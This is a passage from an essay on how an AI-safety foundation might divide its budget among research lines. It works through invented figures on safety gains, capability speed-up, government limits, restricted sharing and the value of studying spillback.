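| Patient (ρ/λ = 0.1) | 74% | 69% | 0.87 |

A field can therefore deserve money despite its harmful direct effect if it contributes enough to protective fields. The patient funder's 69% is probably too high, because the example keeps the harm fixed at 0.3, and a funder who gives more weight to future vaccines should also give more weight to future bioweapons. A funder who expects the main danger within a few years should behave more like the impatient funder, because indirect benefits may arrive too late.

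Liu and Ma also find that a country learning mostly from foreign research should put less of its own money into central fields. A small foundation is in a similar position because others will pay for most of the basic research it relies on. It can therefore concentrate on work with a direct safety output.

### A portfolio of four lines

Suppose a foundation choosing between AI safety projects has estimates for four research lines, with all figures invented for this example. Each unit of money, say $10 million, lowers the hazard by the percentage in the second column and speeds up AI development by the percentage in the third. The remaining columns give the net reduction in hazard after subtracting the hazard added by the speed-up.

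| Research line | Safety gain | Speed-up | Net if a 1% speed-up adds 0.53% to the hazard | Net if it adds 0.36% | Net if it removes 0.07% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 0.2% | 0% | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Evaluation | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.26% | 0.31% |
| Interpretability | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.29% | 0.33% | 0.41% |
| Preference training | 0.6% | 1.5% | −0.20% | 0.06% | 0.71% |

The 0.36% and −0.07% figures come from the earlier cases, which use an average hazard date of 10 months. The −0.07% case also assumes that half of safety progress arrives with capability itself. The 0.53% figure uses an average date of 12 months and assumes that all safety progress takes time.

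Interpretability ranks above evaluation, and evaluation above theory, in all three columns. Only preference training (training on human ratings) changes rank, from last to first. It ranks first if a 1% speed-up raises hazard by less than about 0.15%, ranks last above about 0.27%, and does net harm above 0.4%. If the three values in the table are equally likely, their average is about 0.27%, and preference training ranks last by a very small margin. The foundation can therefore fund the other three lines without settling the argument about acceleration.

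The order of theory, evaluation and interpretability holds only while a 1% speed-up raises hazard by less than 1%. At exactly 1%, all three tie at 0.2%, and above that their order reverses. With Gan's timing, the increase in hazard was 0.84%, which keeps the order in the table but leaves interpretability only 0.03 points ahead of theory.

Links between research lines could also change the ranking. Suppose a unit of theory also produces half a unit of extra interpretability results. Theory then gains another 0.2% of safety, but it also adds 0.1% of speed-up, so its spillback is no longer zero. If each 1% of speed-up cancels 0.36% of safety, theory's net effect rises to 0.36%, ahead of interpretability.

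Ranking the lines of research isn't enough to divide the budget, because the best line eventually runs out of good projects. If each additional unit in a line achieves half as much as the one before, with half the speed-up, a foundation with four units should fund two of interpretability and one each of evaluation and theory, whether a speed-up raises the hazard by 0.36% or 0.53%. If a speed-up slightly lowers the hazard, the foundation should instead fund two units of preference training and one each of interpretability and evaluation, so the disagreement about acceleration affects half the budget.

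### Reordering the funding

The foundation can reorder its own funding without anyone's permission. Guest and colleagues recommend that public-interest funders start with work that greatly reduces large-scale risks relative to how much it increases AI systems' usefulness, since companies will pay for usefulness anyway. Their examples are training systems not to seek power, making them honest, detecting unusual behaviour, and creating small examples of dangerous failures to study. But they don't advise funding only these. Some reviewers disagreed with the examples, and a large funder may find that others have already paid for the best projects.

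Reordering does little to reduce spillback from work that companies fund themselves. If the foundation drops preference training and a company soon does it instead, the foundation has prevented little of the speed-up, but it has freed money for work that might not otherwise happen.

### Adding limits on capability research

Whether a limit changes the ranking depends on its form. Suppose a government slows AI development by a fixed 1.5%. Each 1% of slowing lowers the hazard by 0.36%, so the hazard falls by 0.54%. That reduction occurs whichever line the foundation funds, so interpretability still beats preference training, with a total reduction of 0.87% against 0.60%. It would be wrong to credit preference training with the government's reduction just because the slowdown happens to cancel that line's spillback.

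If the government instead limits the pace of capability growth and AI developers are already at the limit, spillback can't speed them up. Only each research line's safety gain then matters, and preference training ranks first, with 0.6% against interpretability's 0.4%. This holds only if the limit applies to capability itself, because a limit on compute wouldn't stop a new training method from getting more capability out of the same chips.

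Limits on speed may also achieve more than requirements to do safety research. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories racing for a commercial prize, again starting from a 75% risk. Requiring each laboratory to devote 25% of its compute to safety lowers the risk to 53.6%. A common rule on how much compute goes to capability research, chosen to serve the laboratories' joint interests, lengthens the timeline from 18 months to 69 and lowers the risk to 4.1%. When only one laboratory adopts that rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

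The contrast is large partly because the model assumes that safety researchers keep learning at a steady rate throughout the extra 51 months. The laboratories' eagerness to race is also an input, fitted so that they put half their compute into capability research. If a speed-up lowers the hazard, as in the table's last column, a limit does harm. A foundation can rarely impose a limit, but it can pay for the verification methods that a common rule would need.

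### Restricting who sees the results

A foundation can make restricted sharing a condition of a grant. Guest and colleagues suggested restricted sharing for some dual-use findings, possibly through national AI safety institutes or an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. But they expect it to be the wrong strategy in many cases, partly because it prevents outsiders from building on the findings.

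Whether to restrict a result depends on how much of its capability speed-up and how much of its safety gain the restriction blocks. Suppose the restriction halves the speed-up but also removes a quarter of the safety gain, and a 1% speed-up causes a 0.36% loss.

| Research line | Net effect with open publication | Net effect with restricted sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 0.26% | 0.21% |
| Interpretability | 0.33% | 0.26% |
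| Preference training | 0.06% | 0.18% |

Restricted sharing improves the result for preference training but worsens it for the other two, so a foundation that applied it to every grant would lose safety on most of them. Even for preference training, the assumption that restriction halves the speed-up is optimistic, because restricted sharing does little to reduce spillback through revenue.

A workable condition would name who receives the method and give at least one independent reviewer full access, so that secrecy doesn't hide mistakes. It would also set a date for reconsidering publication, since a restriction has little point once rivals have found the same method. The foundation should agree on the terms with the researchers before the work starts, when they don't yet have a result they are eager to publish.

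The racing model also supports openness. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its own research added. In the model, they then slow to the pace of the common rule. A foundation shouldn't count on this effect, because real publication is late and partial and also reaches foreign rivals. But sharing a finding with only one laboratory could widen that laboratory's lead and give the others more reason to hurry.

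### Paying to learn the size of spillback first

In Gan's allocation model, the regulator's worst regret across the 13 versions is 5.90 points. It occurs in a version that combines spillback with safety research whose output grows with the laboratory's total compute. Learning whether spillback exists would remove all of that regret, while learning whether safety research is unproductive would remove none. The calculation assumes that the information is free and perfectly accurate.

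The value to the foundation of learning the size of a speed-up depends on whether the answer could change a grant. Suppose each 1% speed-up subtracts 0.36 percentage points from a grant's net effect, and preference training causes a speed-up of either 0.2% or 2.8%, with equal chances. Its net effect is then either 0.53% or −0.41%. With one unit to spend and no further information, the foundation should fund interpretability, which has an effect of 0.33%. If it could learn from a study which case is true, it would fund preference training half the time, and its average result would rise to 0.43%. The study is therefore worth up to about 23% of the unit.

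A study that gives the right answer only 80% of the time is worth far less. A favourable result would still leave a one-in-five chance of the harmful case, so the foundation should pay at most about 2% of the unit for the study. Studying evaluation's spillback would be worth nothing here, because evaluation ranks below interpretability and above theory whether its speed-up is zero or 0.2%.

People can learn some things about a technology's harms only by using it. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) models two competing technologies, either of which may be harmful. If a technology has a 40% chance of being harmful and half of all industries use it for a period without trouble, the chance falls to 25%. If every industry does, it falls to zero. Early bans can therefore prevent useful learning, and in many cases making firms pay for harm afterwards works better.

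Gans also finds a reason to put more research into the leading technology before anyone knows whether it is harmful. With enough progress, its benefits may exceed the harm even in the bad case. This argument applies poorly to hazardous AI capabilities. In the main version of the model, the harm doesn't grow as the technology improves, whereas more capable AI may do more harm. Firms in that version can also abandon the technology once they see the damage, but nobody can withdraw a published method. Finally, a company can't compensate people for a catastrophe that destroys it too.

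The foundation can learn something about preference training without fully releasing the work. It can pay for a small pilot under restricted sharing, measure how much the method improves general ability and how strongly users prefer the result, and publish only if the likely speed-up is small enough. A pilot won't show how much investment a successful product would attract, which was the main point of dispute over ChatGPT. Unless the foundation has other evidence about investment, the pilot is closer to the 80% case than to the perfect one, so it should be cheap, and the rest of the money can go to the other three lines in the meantime.
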